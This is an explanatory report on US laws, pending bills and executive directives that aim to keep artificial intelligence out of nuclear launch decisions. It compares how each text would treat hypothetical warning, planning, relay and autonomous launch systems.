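# Statutes and executive policy for keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

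## How a nuclear launch is ordered and where AI could enter

In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons. The rest of the procedure serves to inform the president or carry out the order. It relies on satellites and radars that look for missiles, command centres that assess the sensor data, radios that reach submarines under water, and crews who turn keys. The military calls this system nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The Pentagon is replacing much of the equipment, some of it decades old, and its nuclear commanders intend to use artificial intelligence as they do so. Congress and the same commanders have stated in writing that humans will keep the decision to launch. How much such a rule achieves depends on where in the procedure AI could do harm, which includes steps before the launch.

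Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in NC3, which grew over decades without a single design. Under the "always/never" requirement that governs the whole system, the forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, in any conditions, and must never launch or detonate a weapon without one, or by accident. These two requirements conflict, and AI affects both. Software that speeds an order to the missile crews helps meet the "always" requirement, but threatens the "never" requirement if an attacker fools it.

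### Who decides

The president can ask for advice before ordering a nuclear launch but doesn't need anyone's consent. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which works for Congress. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. Officers are required to obey only lawful orders, but CRS expects doubts about an order's legality to be more likely to lead to consultation, and perhaps a changed order, than to a refusal.

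The source of this power is less settled than its extent. The Congressional Research Service treats it as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it largely to policy tradition, starting with a 1948 National Security Council paper, NSC-30, and notes that people often cite the commander-in-chief role as its legal basis. The distinction matters for drafting a statute because Congress can legislate over a tradition more easily than over a constitutional power. Sole presidential authority has support inside the military. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, from autumn 2025, the nominee to lead US Strategic Command (STRATCOM, which runs the nuclear forces) answered only "Yes" when asked whether the president should keep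 it.

Sole authority is partly a safeguard. Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start Nuclear War* that it helps ensure that a rogue commander, or a mistake in a silo or submarine, cannot start a nuclear war. A machine that launched by itself would violate sole authority just as a rogue colonel would. But sole authority only settles who may decide. A rule about AI has to address separately whether a president could hand the decision to a machine in advance, or decide based solely on a machine's output.

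In the United States, the president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons, but nobody below the president can carry out that decision alone. Under the two-person rule, which *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes among the system's human safeguards, two authorised operators must independently confirm an order and act on it. "Split knowledge" arrangements also divide information so that no single person knows enough to arm or fire a weapon.

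### How many minutes

According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Hays allows "only minutes" for some submarine-launched weapons. If the president wants to fire back before the warheads land, detection, assessment, decision, transmission and launch must all fit inside the flight time. By some analysts' estimates, that leaves under 10 minutes for the president to take in the warning, weigh the options and choose, presumably in the case of the longer flight. The mechanical steps take just as long when the missile starts closer, so a submarine attack would leave the president less time, possibly almost none.

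The president does not have to decide before the missiles land, however. Submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike and bombers can leave their bases early, so a president could wait for the first detonations, or for the end of the attack, before responding. The United States is deliberately vague about which of these options it prefers. It has also never renounced first use, so a president could order a strike with no missile in the air and no deadline. The usual argument for automation is speed, which is urgent in only some of these situations. In the slower ones, software may have had days to shape what the president believes.

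### Old automation and new

Computers have been part of NC3 from the start. SAGE, the air defence network the United States began building in the early 1950s, processed radar data and guided interceptors towards bombers. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System filtered cluttered radar returns that unaided operators could not have sorted, and by the 1970s the Defense Support Program satellites were automatically detecting missile plumes against background infrared. Hays sees these systems as forerunners of today's tools, though he considers the new ones far faster and much broader in scope.

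Fixed automation and machine learning also differ in how the machine's behaviour is set, which matters more for a statute or policy. In fixed automation, engineers write down what the machine will do, such as raise an alert if the infrared signal stays above a threshold for a set number of seconds. Testers can then check the machine against that specification. In machine learning, a program adjusts many internal numbers until its outputs match a set of examples, and often nobody can state the rule that results. Because nobody has examples of a large nuclear attack, developers must train such a system on test launches, simulations and guesswork, and its behaviour in a real attack would be hard to predict. Language models, the machine-learning systems behind chatbots, learn from text and produce text, so they could summarise intelligence or draft options. When one errs, it produces a plausible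 paragraph, which may be harder to catch than a false blip on a radar screen.

### Warning and assessment

The launch sequence has six stages: warning, assessment, options, presidential decision, authentication and transmission, and execution. It begins when infrared satellites detect a rocket, within minutes of lift-off. Ground radars then track the missile. Commanders want indications from independent kinds of sensor before they believe an attack is under way.

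AI could help here by separating real launches from space debris or reflected sunlight, and the Missile Defense Agency has already experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in clutter. In Section 1638 of the *FY2025 NDAA*, the annual defence policy law, the U.S. Congress named early warning networks among the places where AI might strengthen security. Correll told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he wanted to bring "non-traditional" sensors into the warning system. He did not mention AI in that answer, but merging the extra data is an obvious use for machine learning.

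Responsibility for merging missile-warning data is divided. US Space Command runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that combines their data, while STRATCOM is responsible for the integrity of the whole warning and assessment system. A rule that applies only to STRATCOM could therefore fail to cover the software that first identifies a missile.

Officials assess a possible attack in a series of scripted conference calls. On the first, officers weigh the warning data. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, the president, the secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, STRATCOM and others join a missile attack conference. In November 1979 a training tape at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, caused a false alarm, but the officers on the first call did not go on to the second.

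Hays thinks AI could help at this point by supplying better data, which could give decision makers more certainty earlier and leave time for longer conferences with more people. He also reports the fear that automated aids would raise the risk of miscalculation. The time saved helps only if commanders use it to deliberate, and the same tool would also let them act faster. Outsiders cannot tell which is more likely. The Pentagon's directives for certifying NC3 systems are secret, so the public does not know what test a machine-learning system would have to pass before its output reached one of these calls, or whether any system has been put through it.

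### Options and the decision

The president chooses from prepared war plans. A military aide who is always nearby carries a book of them in a satchel known as the "football", and if time allows, STRATCOM can build a new option to fit the crisis. AI could model how a conflict might escalate, simulate an adversary's reaction, or suggest an option that planners had missed, much like a war game run in nearly real time. The government has shown interest in such uses. Section 1638 mentions more efficient planning, and the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Cortino and Murphy quote, included "advanced decision support technology" among its measures for NC3. General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making".

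Software can influence the decision at this stage without making it. If it has ranked the options and discarded some, the president chooses only from those that remain. Hays sorts possible uses of AI by risk, placing targeting help in the middle band and crisis advice that leaders treat as authoritative under time pressure in the top one. The bands are his own illustration and he offers no measurements to support them, but they show that he sees the danger as arising well before the launch itself. The plans are secret, as is any software now used to help write them.

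The President listens to a briefing and then gives the decision aloud. Cotton promised that a human would remain "in the loop" "for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". Read literally, "informing" extends that promise back to the satellites, but whether STRATCOM reads it that way is not public. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to integrate AI into the critical decision nodes of NC3. Salem, in *STRATCOM*, reported that at the command's Deterrence Symposium later that year Correll, by then its commander, listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems alongside the modernisation of NC3. That places AI in the same programme of work, but not at any particular stage of a launch.

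### Transmission and execution

To give the order, the president proves his identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit". The Pentagon's command centre and STRATCOM then turn the order into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted code, and send it simultaneously by satellite, ordinary radio, and very low frequency signals, which penetrate seawater and which aircraft transmit from long trailing antennas. Crews compare the message with sealed codes they already hold. Some automation at this stage dates to 1961, when the United States developed a rocket that would broadcast launch codes from the sky if leaders could no longer transmit them.

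Here AI could detect jamming or a forged message and find another path faster than any operator. Hays puts one such use in his middle band because software that rearranges the network might accidentally cut off a key decision maker, and authority would then pass to whoever was still connected. This would not violate a ban on autonomous launch, because no one would have launched anything.

Crews in missile silos then validate the message through dual-key systems, while submarine and bomber crews follow their own procedures. Commanders can recall a bomber, but they cannot disable a land-based missile once it has left the silo. Most US weapons also carry permissive action links, electronic locks that open only to an authenticated code. Details of the modern locks are secret. AI could monitor these systems for anomalies, but it could also remove a delay that designers deliberately built into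 the locks to give people a last chance to check. Maintenance forecasting and crew training are safer uses, and Hays rates both as low risk. Official policy is firmest at this stage. In Section 1638, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. According to Hays, most analysts would give AI no part in launch authority.

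### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the machine doesn't act until a person takes a required step. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervisor stops it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody has a chance to intervene, and a nuclear launch of this kind is called an autonomous launch. Decision support is software that only informs or advises the people who decide, and it covers nearly everything officials have publicly described.

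The phrase "in the loop" covers more than it seems to. Cortino and Murphy take it to mean that humans are the authoritative and morally responsible decision makers on lethal force. A president who orders a strike because of a false machine report meets that definition, and also the stricter design test. Hays warns that nominal oversight often fails under time pressure, overload or automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation when other evidence should overrule it. Some people therefore ask for "meaningful human control", which requires that the person has the information, time and power to decide otherwise, though they disagree about what that takes in practice. In its response for a 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons, the US government argued that "human in the loop" obscures how little human interaction many existing weapons involve, but Cotton's pledge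 used the phrase the following year.

### Statute and directive

General Cotton's pledge in testimony to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" is a promise that his successor can drop. A directive ranks higher. The president or a department can issue one alone, quickly and if necessary in secret, so it can deal with classified equipment in detail, but a later president or secretary can withdraw it just as quickly. A statute is more durable, because it needs both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto, and afterwards only another law, its own expiry date or a court can remove it. But a statute is not necessarily stricter. The operative sentence of Section 1638 declares US policy and what AI "should not" do, with no express prohibition or penalty, and is less firmly worded than Cotton's pledge.

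So the people drafting the rule have to decide which of the six stages it can bar AI from, and how to keep it in force after they leave office.

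## Deciding what the rule should forbid

American legislators have written at least seven versions of the rule since 2023. All the sponsors want a person in charge of a nuclear launch, but they disagree about which act to bar AI from. The same software can therefore be illegal under one version and legal under another. Only section 1638(b) of the fiscal 2025 NDAA is law. The other six are bills, five of them from 2026.

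### The seven texts

Senator Ed Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and two House colleagues made the first attempt at a rule in 2023. Their bill would deny federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system "not subject to meaningful human control", or for letting such a system "select or engage targets" for a launch. These quotations come from techyes' *Ai nuclear weapon launch ban bill markey lieu beyer buck*, which appears to be a repost of a 2023 news story.

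Congress chose something milder in section 1638(b), a statement of policy that AI "should not" compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the functioning of the weapons, the checks on messages from commanders, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the provision allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while people still decide whether to use the weapons.

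The 2026 bills all began in the U.S. Senate. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113) in March. In June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), and Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee reported its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Its AI provisions largely follow the Coons-Reed bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

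| Text | Whom it binds | Act it forbids | Technology it names | Exceptions to the nuclear clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markey–Lieu | Anyone spending federal money | Launching, or to "select or engage targets" for a launch | Autonomous weapons systems | Systems under "meaningful human control" |
| Section 1638(b) | Nobody by name; declares US policy | None; AI "should not" compromise safeguards | AI | None needed |
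| Coons–Reed | The Secretary of Defense | "the decision to initiate the launch" | AI and "autonomy" | Whatever "another statute" provides |
| S. 4784 | The military | "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" | AI and autonomy | The Arms Control Association calls the ban categorical |
| Slotkin | The Department of Defense | "execution of launching or detonating" | AI | None; the bill's waiver covers only its autonomous-weapons clause |
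| Gillibrand | The Department of Defense | "selection of targets" and "execution of launching or detonating" | AI | Cyber defence, force protection, counterintelligence, informed consent |
| Schiff | Users of Pentagon AI, including other agencies that receive it | "removing a human from the chain of decisionmaking" | AI | Cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, systems that are not weapons, and several more |

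All four stand-alone 2026 bills use the definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set, and describes them as using models to work out options. That plainly includes neural networks and language models, but probably not a timer wired to a radio receiver. Coons and Reed close that gap by also naming "autonomy", which they define as a capability that makes an action "automatic", or self-governing with minimal human oversight.

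None of the prohibitions names the president, who alone can decide to launch. Coons and Reed address the Secretary of Defense, whose consent a president doesn't need. If a president asked a commercial chatbot on a White House computer whether to strike, neither the secretary nor the Department of Defense, which Slotkin and Gillibrand bind, would have used AI. The Markey–Lieu limit applies to federal money beyond the Pentagon's, but covers only weapons systems. Under Schiff, an agency that receives a Pentagon AI system, or products derived from one, takes on the same prohibitions. The Pentagon runs most of NC3, which makes these gaps less important, but the clauses are weakest in the White House, where the briefing takes place. Whether Congress could bind the president directly is a constitutional question.

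### Six systems to test them on

Six hypothetical systems help compare the wordings. Suppose the Pentagon owns all of them and people still perform every step the software doesn't.

- The warning scorer turns satellite and radar data into a probability that an attack is under way.
- The option ranker orders the prepared strike plans by predicted outcome and drops the worst.
- The briefing writer, a language model, drafts what the president will hear.
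- The order relay checks that a launch order is genuine and finds a route to the crews.
- The pre-armed launcher, which a president switches on during a crisis, fires by itself if its links to the country's leaders fail.
- The aim-point seeker is a missile that people launch and that then chooses where to strike.

The table applies only the nuclear clause of each text. Some of the bills also have general rules on autonomous weapons, which could cover the aim-point seeker.

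| Text | Warning scorer | Option ranker | Briefing writer | Order relay | Pre-armed launcher | Aim-point seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markey–Lieu | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable | Arguable |
| Section 1638(b) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if checks stay sound | Against policy | Arguable |
| Coons–Reed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Arguable | Allowed |
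| S. 4784 | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Arguable | Probably allowed |
| Slotkin | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable | Barred if it uses AI | Arguable |
| Gillibrand | Allowed | Arguable | Allowed | Arguable | Barred if it uses AI | Probably barred |
| Schiff | Allowed if people stay in the chain | Allowed if people stay in the chain | Allowed if people stay in the chain | Allowed if people stay in the chain | Barred if it uses AI | Probably barred |

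A government lawyer could argue several of these entries the other way, but those on the left side of the table are fairly solid. Nobody has written a clause that clearly bars the warning scorer, the option ranker or the briefing writer, and those three are closest to what the Pentagon has publicly said it wants. More surprisingly, no row has a firm "barred" for the pre-armed launcher, the machine most people have in mind when they call for a ban.

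### Decision or execution

The president decides on a launch and crews execute it, so a clause about one act can miss the other. Suppose a president tells his aides to do whatever the model recommends. The model recommends a strike, an officer transmits the order, and crews turn their keys. Coons and Reed would have a good argument that software had made the decision, although the president could reply that he decided by adopting the recommendation. Slotkin's wording wouldn't cover the case, because people executed the launch.

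That is probably not what Slotkin wants. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) justifies the clause by saying that the "decision to launch nuclear weapons" should remain with the commander in chief, "not machines". In a press release she promised that the bill would ensure "a human is on the switch", which describes the text better. News coverage also confuses launching with deciding to launch. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the committee's bill essentially bans using AI "to launch nuclear weapons", but the committee's words cover the decision to launch.

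The word "execution" is ambiguous when applied to the order relay. Under Coons–Reed the relay is lawful, since the president has already decided by the time it runs. Under the Slotkin and Gillibrand bills, its legality depends on when the execution of a launch begins. If execution begins when crews in the silo validate the message, a machine-learning router further upstream is allowed. If it begins when the Pentagon's command centre sends the message, the bills would outlaw a tool meant to reject forged orders and get real ones past jamming. The Gillibrand bill exempts AI that defends military networks and weapons systems against malicious cyber activity, which might cover spotting a forgery but probably not choosing a radio path.

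The Coons–Reed bill is also ambiguous, because it says the secretary may not use AI "for the decision". This could cover consulting an AI forecast before choosing, in which case the clause would bar all three advisory systems in the table. The rest of the bill suggests a narrower reading, since its opening policy is to maximise the use of autonomy and AI as far as practicable. A drafter who intended the narrower reading could remove the ambiguity by writing "to make the decision".

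### Launch, detonation and targets

"Launch" fits missiles, but it is an awkward word for a bomb dropped from an aircraft and doesn't cover a warhead already in the air. Slotkin, Gillibrand and the Senate committee therefore add detonation. This helps with bombs but makes the aim-point seeker harder to judge. Under Slotkin's bill, software that steers a warhead to its burst point might be part of executing the detonation, or it might be guidance, which the clause doesn't mention.

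Gillibrand deals with the problem more directly by forbidding the use of AI to select nuclear targets. The Arms Control Association singles out this ban as missing from the committee's text. Of all the clauses, it applies at the earliest stage, because planners choose most targets when they write the war plans, long before any crisis. A program that picked targets for those plans would break the rule even if it ran years before a launch, under no time pressure.

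It's less clear whether the ban covers the option ranker. Each plan contains its targets, so a program that discards plans also discards targets, which could count as selecting them. But Gillibrand's bill treats "target recommendation" as a separate use of AI from the selection of nuclear targets, and it allows AI to support prioritisation and recommendations generally. A court would probably conclude from this that ranking isn't selecting. If Gillibrand wants the ban to cover the ranker, she needs to add a sentence specifying how many options a person must see, or who may remove one.

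The same bill permits terminal guidance if an operator keeps the choice of target. A missile that corrects its course towards the silo people chose would therefore be homing, while one that switched from the silo to a nearby command bunker would be selecting a target. For a weapon with a large blast radius, though, it may be difficult to say how far the aim point can move before it counts as a new target.

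### Banning a technology or requiring a person

A drafter can forbid machines from doing something or require a person to do it. Only the first option requires the drafter to define the machine, although the two sound equivalent.

Under the definition of AI that the 2026 bills share, Slotkin's clause prohibits a pre-armed launcher built from a neural network but may not prohibit one built from a clock and a few relays. The simpler launcher would be at least as dangerous, since it could not tell a war from a power failure. Replacing "AI" with the Coons–Reed term "autonomy" would cover both launchers, but it would also ban the existing missile force. Slotkin's clause applies to the execution of a launch, and missiles are designed to run their ignition and guidance sequences automatically after the crew turns its keys. Coons and Reed can use a broad definition only because they apply it to the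 decision to launch, which no existing missile makes.

Section 1638(b) takes the other approach, which is to require a person. It protects the principle that people must act when the forces carry out a president's decision, which would apply equally to a neural network, a clock or a technology not yet invented. The section applies the principle only to threats from AI, but a later drafter could drop that reference. Schiff also comes close to requiring a person. He forbids "removing a human from the chain of decisionmaking", and his test covers the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of using the software, so nobody would have to prove that the Pentagon meant to remove anyone. He took the rest of the phrase, about actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions, from the Pentagon's 2022 policy.

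If the rule requires only that a person be in the launch chain, almost anyone would satisfy it, including a clerk who presses a button whenever a light turns green. The drafter then has to specify who must act, when, and with what knowledge, which may make the text longer than the ban would have been.

### Arming a system in advance

Supporters of a pre-armed launcher could argue that it satisfies any rule requiring a human decision, because the president considered the matter, chose to switch the system on and accepted the conditions under which it would fire. Leaders often give conditional orders. Supporters could also argue that the launcher serves the "always" half of the always/never requirement, because an enemy who hopes to kill the leadership before it can respond gains nothing if retaliation will follow anyway.

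The objection is that the president arms the system based on a prediction, before the facts are known. Lost communication links are evidence of an attack on the leadership, but a solar storm or a software fault could also cause this. An officer holding a conditional launch order can notice that the lights are still on in Washington, while the launcher checks only the conditions its designers included, and by then nobody can reconsider. If an autonomous launch is defined as one that a machine starts without a human decision at that moment, arming the system beforehand doesn't count as that decision.

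None of the seven texts includes the words "at that moment" or anything similar. Under Coons–Reed, a lawyer defending the launcher could reasonably argue that the decision to initiate the launch was made on the day of arming, and a lawyer attacking it could just as reasonably argue that the decision was made when the machine determined that its conditions were met. Slotkin's and Gillibrand's "execution" is stronger here, because the machine carries out the launch whatever the president did beforehand. Section 1638(b) also refers to human actions in execution, which a launcher that bypasses the crews would eliminate.

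The Markey–Lieu bill's sponsors wrote it with this machine in mind, but their ban could miss a launcher that fires at targets planners chose years ago. The ban depends on the term "autonomous weapons system", which the Gillibrand and Coons–Reed bills define as a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage" targets without further intervention. The launcher engages targets but doesn't select them. Gillibrand's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon even lists "timing of when to fire" among the functions the machine may perform. This vocabulary comes from battlefield weapons, for which the main worry is the choice of target. For a nuclear missile with fixed targets, the only decision left is when to fire. Schiff's definitions avoid this problem, perhaps deliberately: his autonomous weapon can identify, select "or" engage targets, and his semi-autonomous one may only provide "input"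 on timing. If Markey and Lieu's term carries the standard meaning, changing "and" to "or" in that definition would bring the launcher under their ban.

The nuclear clauses from Slotkin, Gillibrand, Schiff, and Coons and Reed all forbid only the use of AI for the nuclear act. Building, testing and installing an AI launch system would not clearly break any of the four, and the first unmistakable violation might be the launch itself. Gillibrand's separate ban on autonomous weapons uses the verbs "develop, procure, field, or employ". Her nuclear clause would be considerably stronger with the same four verbs.

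### What counts as human control

There are two competing phrases for what the person must contribute. "Positive human action", the idea in section 1638(b), concerns whether a person acted. The statute's policy sentence doesn't define it, but the natural reading is that nothing happens unless someone takes a step. This excludes a human on the loop, because in that arrangement the machine proceeds even if its supervisor does nothing. Compliance is also easy to check, because investigators can look for evidence of the action, such as a turned key. But a president who approves a launch on a false report, with four minutes to decide, would still meet the requirement.

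"Meaningful human control", the Markey–Lieu standard, concerns the quality of the human decision. People disagree about how much information, time and power is enough, and about who must have them. A president with the power to refuse may have no time to consider the decision, while the analyst who fed data to the warning scorer may have had plenty of time but no say.

Pentagon policy uses a third phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Arms Control Association notes has never had a clear definition. Coons and Reed try to define it by dividing appropriate judgment for a weapon into two levels, one for systems that pose little or no risk to life if they fail and one for systems that pose moderate or high risk. Their definition fails because it classifies the weapon without specifying how much judgment the operator has to exercise. The committee's version is more concrete.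 It asks for supervision by operators, a way to intervene or stop the system, manual control as a fail-safe, adequate monitoring data, and records of how the system selected targets.

Gillibrand's bill comes closest to writing meaningful human control into law, though it doesn't use the term. For each high-consequence use of AI that the Pentagon approves, an accountable person or chain of people must have training in the system's failure modes, access to the information needed to understand its important outputs, and the "authority and practical ability" to pause or override it. Access to information is required only as far as is "technically feasible", which is a large qualification for neural networks, because even their developers often can't explain their outputs. The bill also doesn't require that people have enough time to decide. Schiff's section on testing weapon systems allows evaluators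 to check that operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject a recommendation, but doesn't require the check.

A drafter could combine these into a standard with all three elements, but it would be hard to apply to the president. A statute can require that an operator have enough time to think, and the Pentagon can redesign the operator's job to allow it, but the president's time is limited by the flight time of an incoming missile. Applied literally, a rule that every launch decision must come with adequate time would forbid firing before the warheads land in the shortest scenarios. Some people would welcome that, but it would change nuclear strategy, and Congress would presumably want to debate the change openly rather than make it inadvertently through a definition.

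### How far back the clause should reach

One argument for a narrow clause is clarity. Officers can remember "no machine may decide to launch" and other governments can repeat it, while "no machine may improperly influence the decision" would need detailed rules on what counts as improper. A narrow clause also allows useful tools, such as a better filter for warning data that could stop a false alarm before it reached the president. For this reason, Encode presents it as a strength that section 1638 allows AI in warning and communications but keeps people in charge of employing nuclear weapons. If Congress banned AI from everything that informs a launch, it might leave commanders with worse data in a crisis.

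Schiff's bill uses the wide clause, but its exceptions make its scope unclear. The clause covers everything critical to informing the president, including all four of the advisory and communications systems in the test. However, it exempts autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that "are not weapon systems", and a warning scorer or a briefing writer would not ordinarily count as a weapon. On that reading, the exception removes most of what the clause was meant to cover. Another provision supports a wider reading, because it extends the same prohibitions to all the department's activities, including planning and intelligence analysis, which would be pointless if only weapons counted. One could also argue that a chatbot isn't an "autonomous system", so the exception wouldn't apply to it. The bill may be either the widest of the seven or one of the narrower ones, and the courts would have to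 decide which.

A narrow clause, however, protects only the last step. By the time the president speaks, software may have scored the attack, discarded some of the options and worded the briefing. If the score is wrong, the president's decision will rest on that error. Automation bias makes the president less likely to catch it, particularly with only minutes to decide. A government could comply fully with Coons–Reed even if software had largely determined the president's answer in advance.

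This seems the stronger argument about where the danger lies, but it doesn't follow that a wider ban is the remedy. The warning scorer can cause a war or prevent one, depending on how well it works and how officers treat it. A review can distinguish between those cases, at least in principle, while a ban can't. Gillibrand's proposal already includes a review process. A high-consequence use of AI would need written approval from an official no lower than an under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, after realistic testing, a legal review, documentation of failure modes and a plan for when the system breaks. The secretary would have to notify Congress 15 days before deployment, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

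Her bill applies this unevenly to nuclear systems. The definition of a high-consequence use mentions anything relating to nuclear command, control and communications, but the only nuclear uses on the list of categories that the secretary must designate are target selection and execution, which the bill forbids elsewhere. The two uses certain to get a review are therefore already forbidden, and a lawyer might even cite the approval process as a sign that the ban isn't absolute. The warning scorer gets a review if the secretary decides it belongs in the catch-all category. Coons and Reed also require reviews of military AI, but like Schiff they exempt autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that aren't weapons.

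The bills already contain most of what a better text needs. That text would require a person with lawful authority to decide on a launch after the events that prompt it, and require people to carry out the order, whatever technology sits in between. It would also forbid building a system that could launch without them. That wording would bar the pre-armed launcher, whether it runs on a neural network or a clock, and permit the order relay. A separate sentence on targets would cover the aim-point seeker. The three advisory systems would remain lawful but would have to pass a review that covers them by name and tests, among other things, whether people have time to disagree. Such a clause would give up the insurance that a pre-armed launcher is supposed to provide. A sponsor would have to defend that loss openly, which may be one reason "decision" and "execution" have stayed so vague.

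## Setting the rule by executive policy

A president could adopt that clause without a sponsor in Congress by signing a memorandum, which could bind every official it covered the same day. Officials have written much of the American rule this way since 2022. For nineteen months it included a flat prohibition, which is more than Congress has enacted. In June 2026, President Donald Trump cancelled the document the prohibition was based on, for stated reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

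### Who makes the rule and who must follow it

Officials make executive rules under authority they already have. The president heads the executive branch and commands the armed forces, so he can instruct both without asking Congress, as long as he stays within the law. For military and intelligence matters he usually does this in a national security memorandum, which gives named officials tasks and deadlines. The defence secretary and his deputy run the Pentagon through numbered directives. Every administration from Bill Clinton's to Joe Biden's also carried out one Nuclear Posture Review. The government uses it to signal its intentions to allies, enemies and military planners, but it reads as strategy and assigns few duties.

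A directive binds only people under the command of the official who issues it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, applies to the secretary's office, the armed services, the Joint Staff, the defence agencies and the combatant commands, which include STRATCOM. It does not apply to the Energy Department, whose laboratories design the warheads, or to the White House staff. A president can bind more of the government, as Trump did by addressing the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to the secretaries of state, energy and the treasury and the director of the CIA, as well as to the Pentagon. Officials who ignore such an order may face discipline, but outsiders can't sue to enforce this one, because it expressly creates no rights against the government.

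Changing an executive policy takes the same approval as issuing it. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, cancelled the 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09 by approving the 2023 edition. Trump did away with his predecessor's AI memorandum in one sentence.

### The sentence and the prohibition

The American promise to keep a human in the loop comes from the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, in which the Pentagon committed to do so, in all cases, for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. General Cotton and Senator Schiff later borrowed this wording. That August, the United States had already made a commitment on human control with Britain and France, in a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations* lists the working paper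 among the nuclear states' statements on the subject. Both texts described how the United States would behave but contained no instructions for managers of software programmes.

Two years later, in October 2024, President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on AI*, known as NSM-25. A framework issued with it listed uses of AI that were prohibited for agencies, including removing the human from the loop for the nuclear actions described in the posture review. An agency's lawyers could now check a proposed system against a prohibition, but they would still have had to work out what "critical to informing" meant. For example, the warning scorer might have broken the rule if it replaced an analyst who used to judge the radar data, but it would not have if it ran alongside the analyst.

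Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told his staff to prepare the national security memorandum that became NSM-25. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The order dealt mostly with civilian AI, and revoking it did not cancel the memorandum. The nuclear prohibition depended on the memorandum, so it stayed in place for another sixteen months, until Trump replaced NSM-25.

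### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Senators and journalists often treat Directive 3000.09 as the Pentagon's rule on keeping humans in charge of weapons. Its policy, assigned duties, review criteria and definitions never mention nuclear weapons, so it applies to a nuclear system only if its general wording covers that system.

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the phrase that Coons and Reed tried to define. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The directive is more specific about procedure. Before the Pentagon formally develops an autonomous weapon, the under secretary for policy, the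 under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve it. They review it again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

The reviewers check that the design leaves room for human judgement and that the weapon will break off, or continue only with further input from an operator, if it can't finish the engagement within the time and area its commanders intended. They also want a legal review and evidence of realistic testing, including against an enemy trying to fool the system. If engineers later make a substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets, the weapon needs a new approval.

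These rules regulate autonomous weapons without banning any. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Official assurances are poor evidence of what a directive requires, since defence officials have misdescribed this one. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects a colonel who said in 2021 that the policy required a human within the decision cycle. In 2026 an unnamed defence official gave nearly the same account to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The text supports CSIS, since it defines weapons that need no further human input and explains how to get one approved.

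The directive gives odd results for the six hypothetical systems. The aim-point seeker would probably need review by the three senior officials, because it picks its own target. The pre-armed launcher might not, because people chose its targets in advance. It could therefore count as semi-autonomous under the directive, as under the Gillibrand bill, and the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from that review. The launcher would still have to pass testing and an ordinary legal review, and an opponent could argue that it leaves no room for human judgement.

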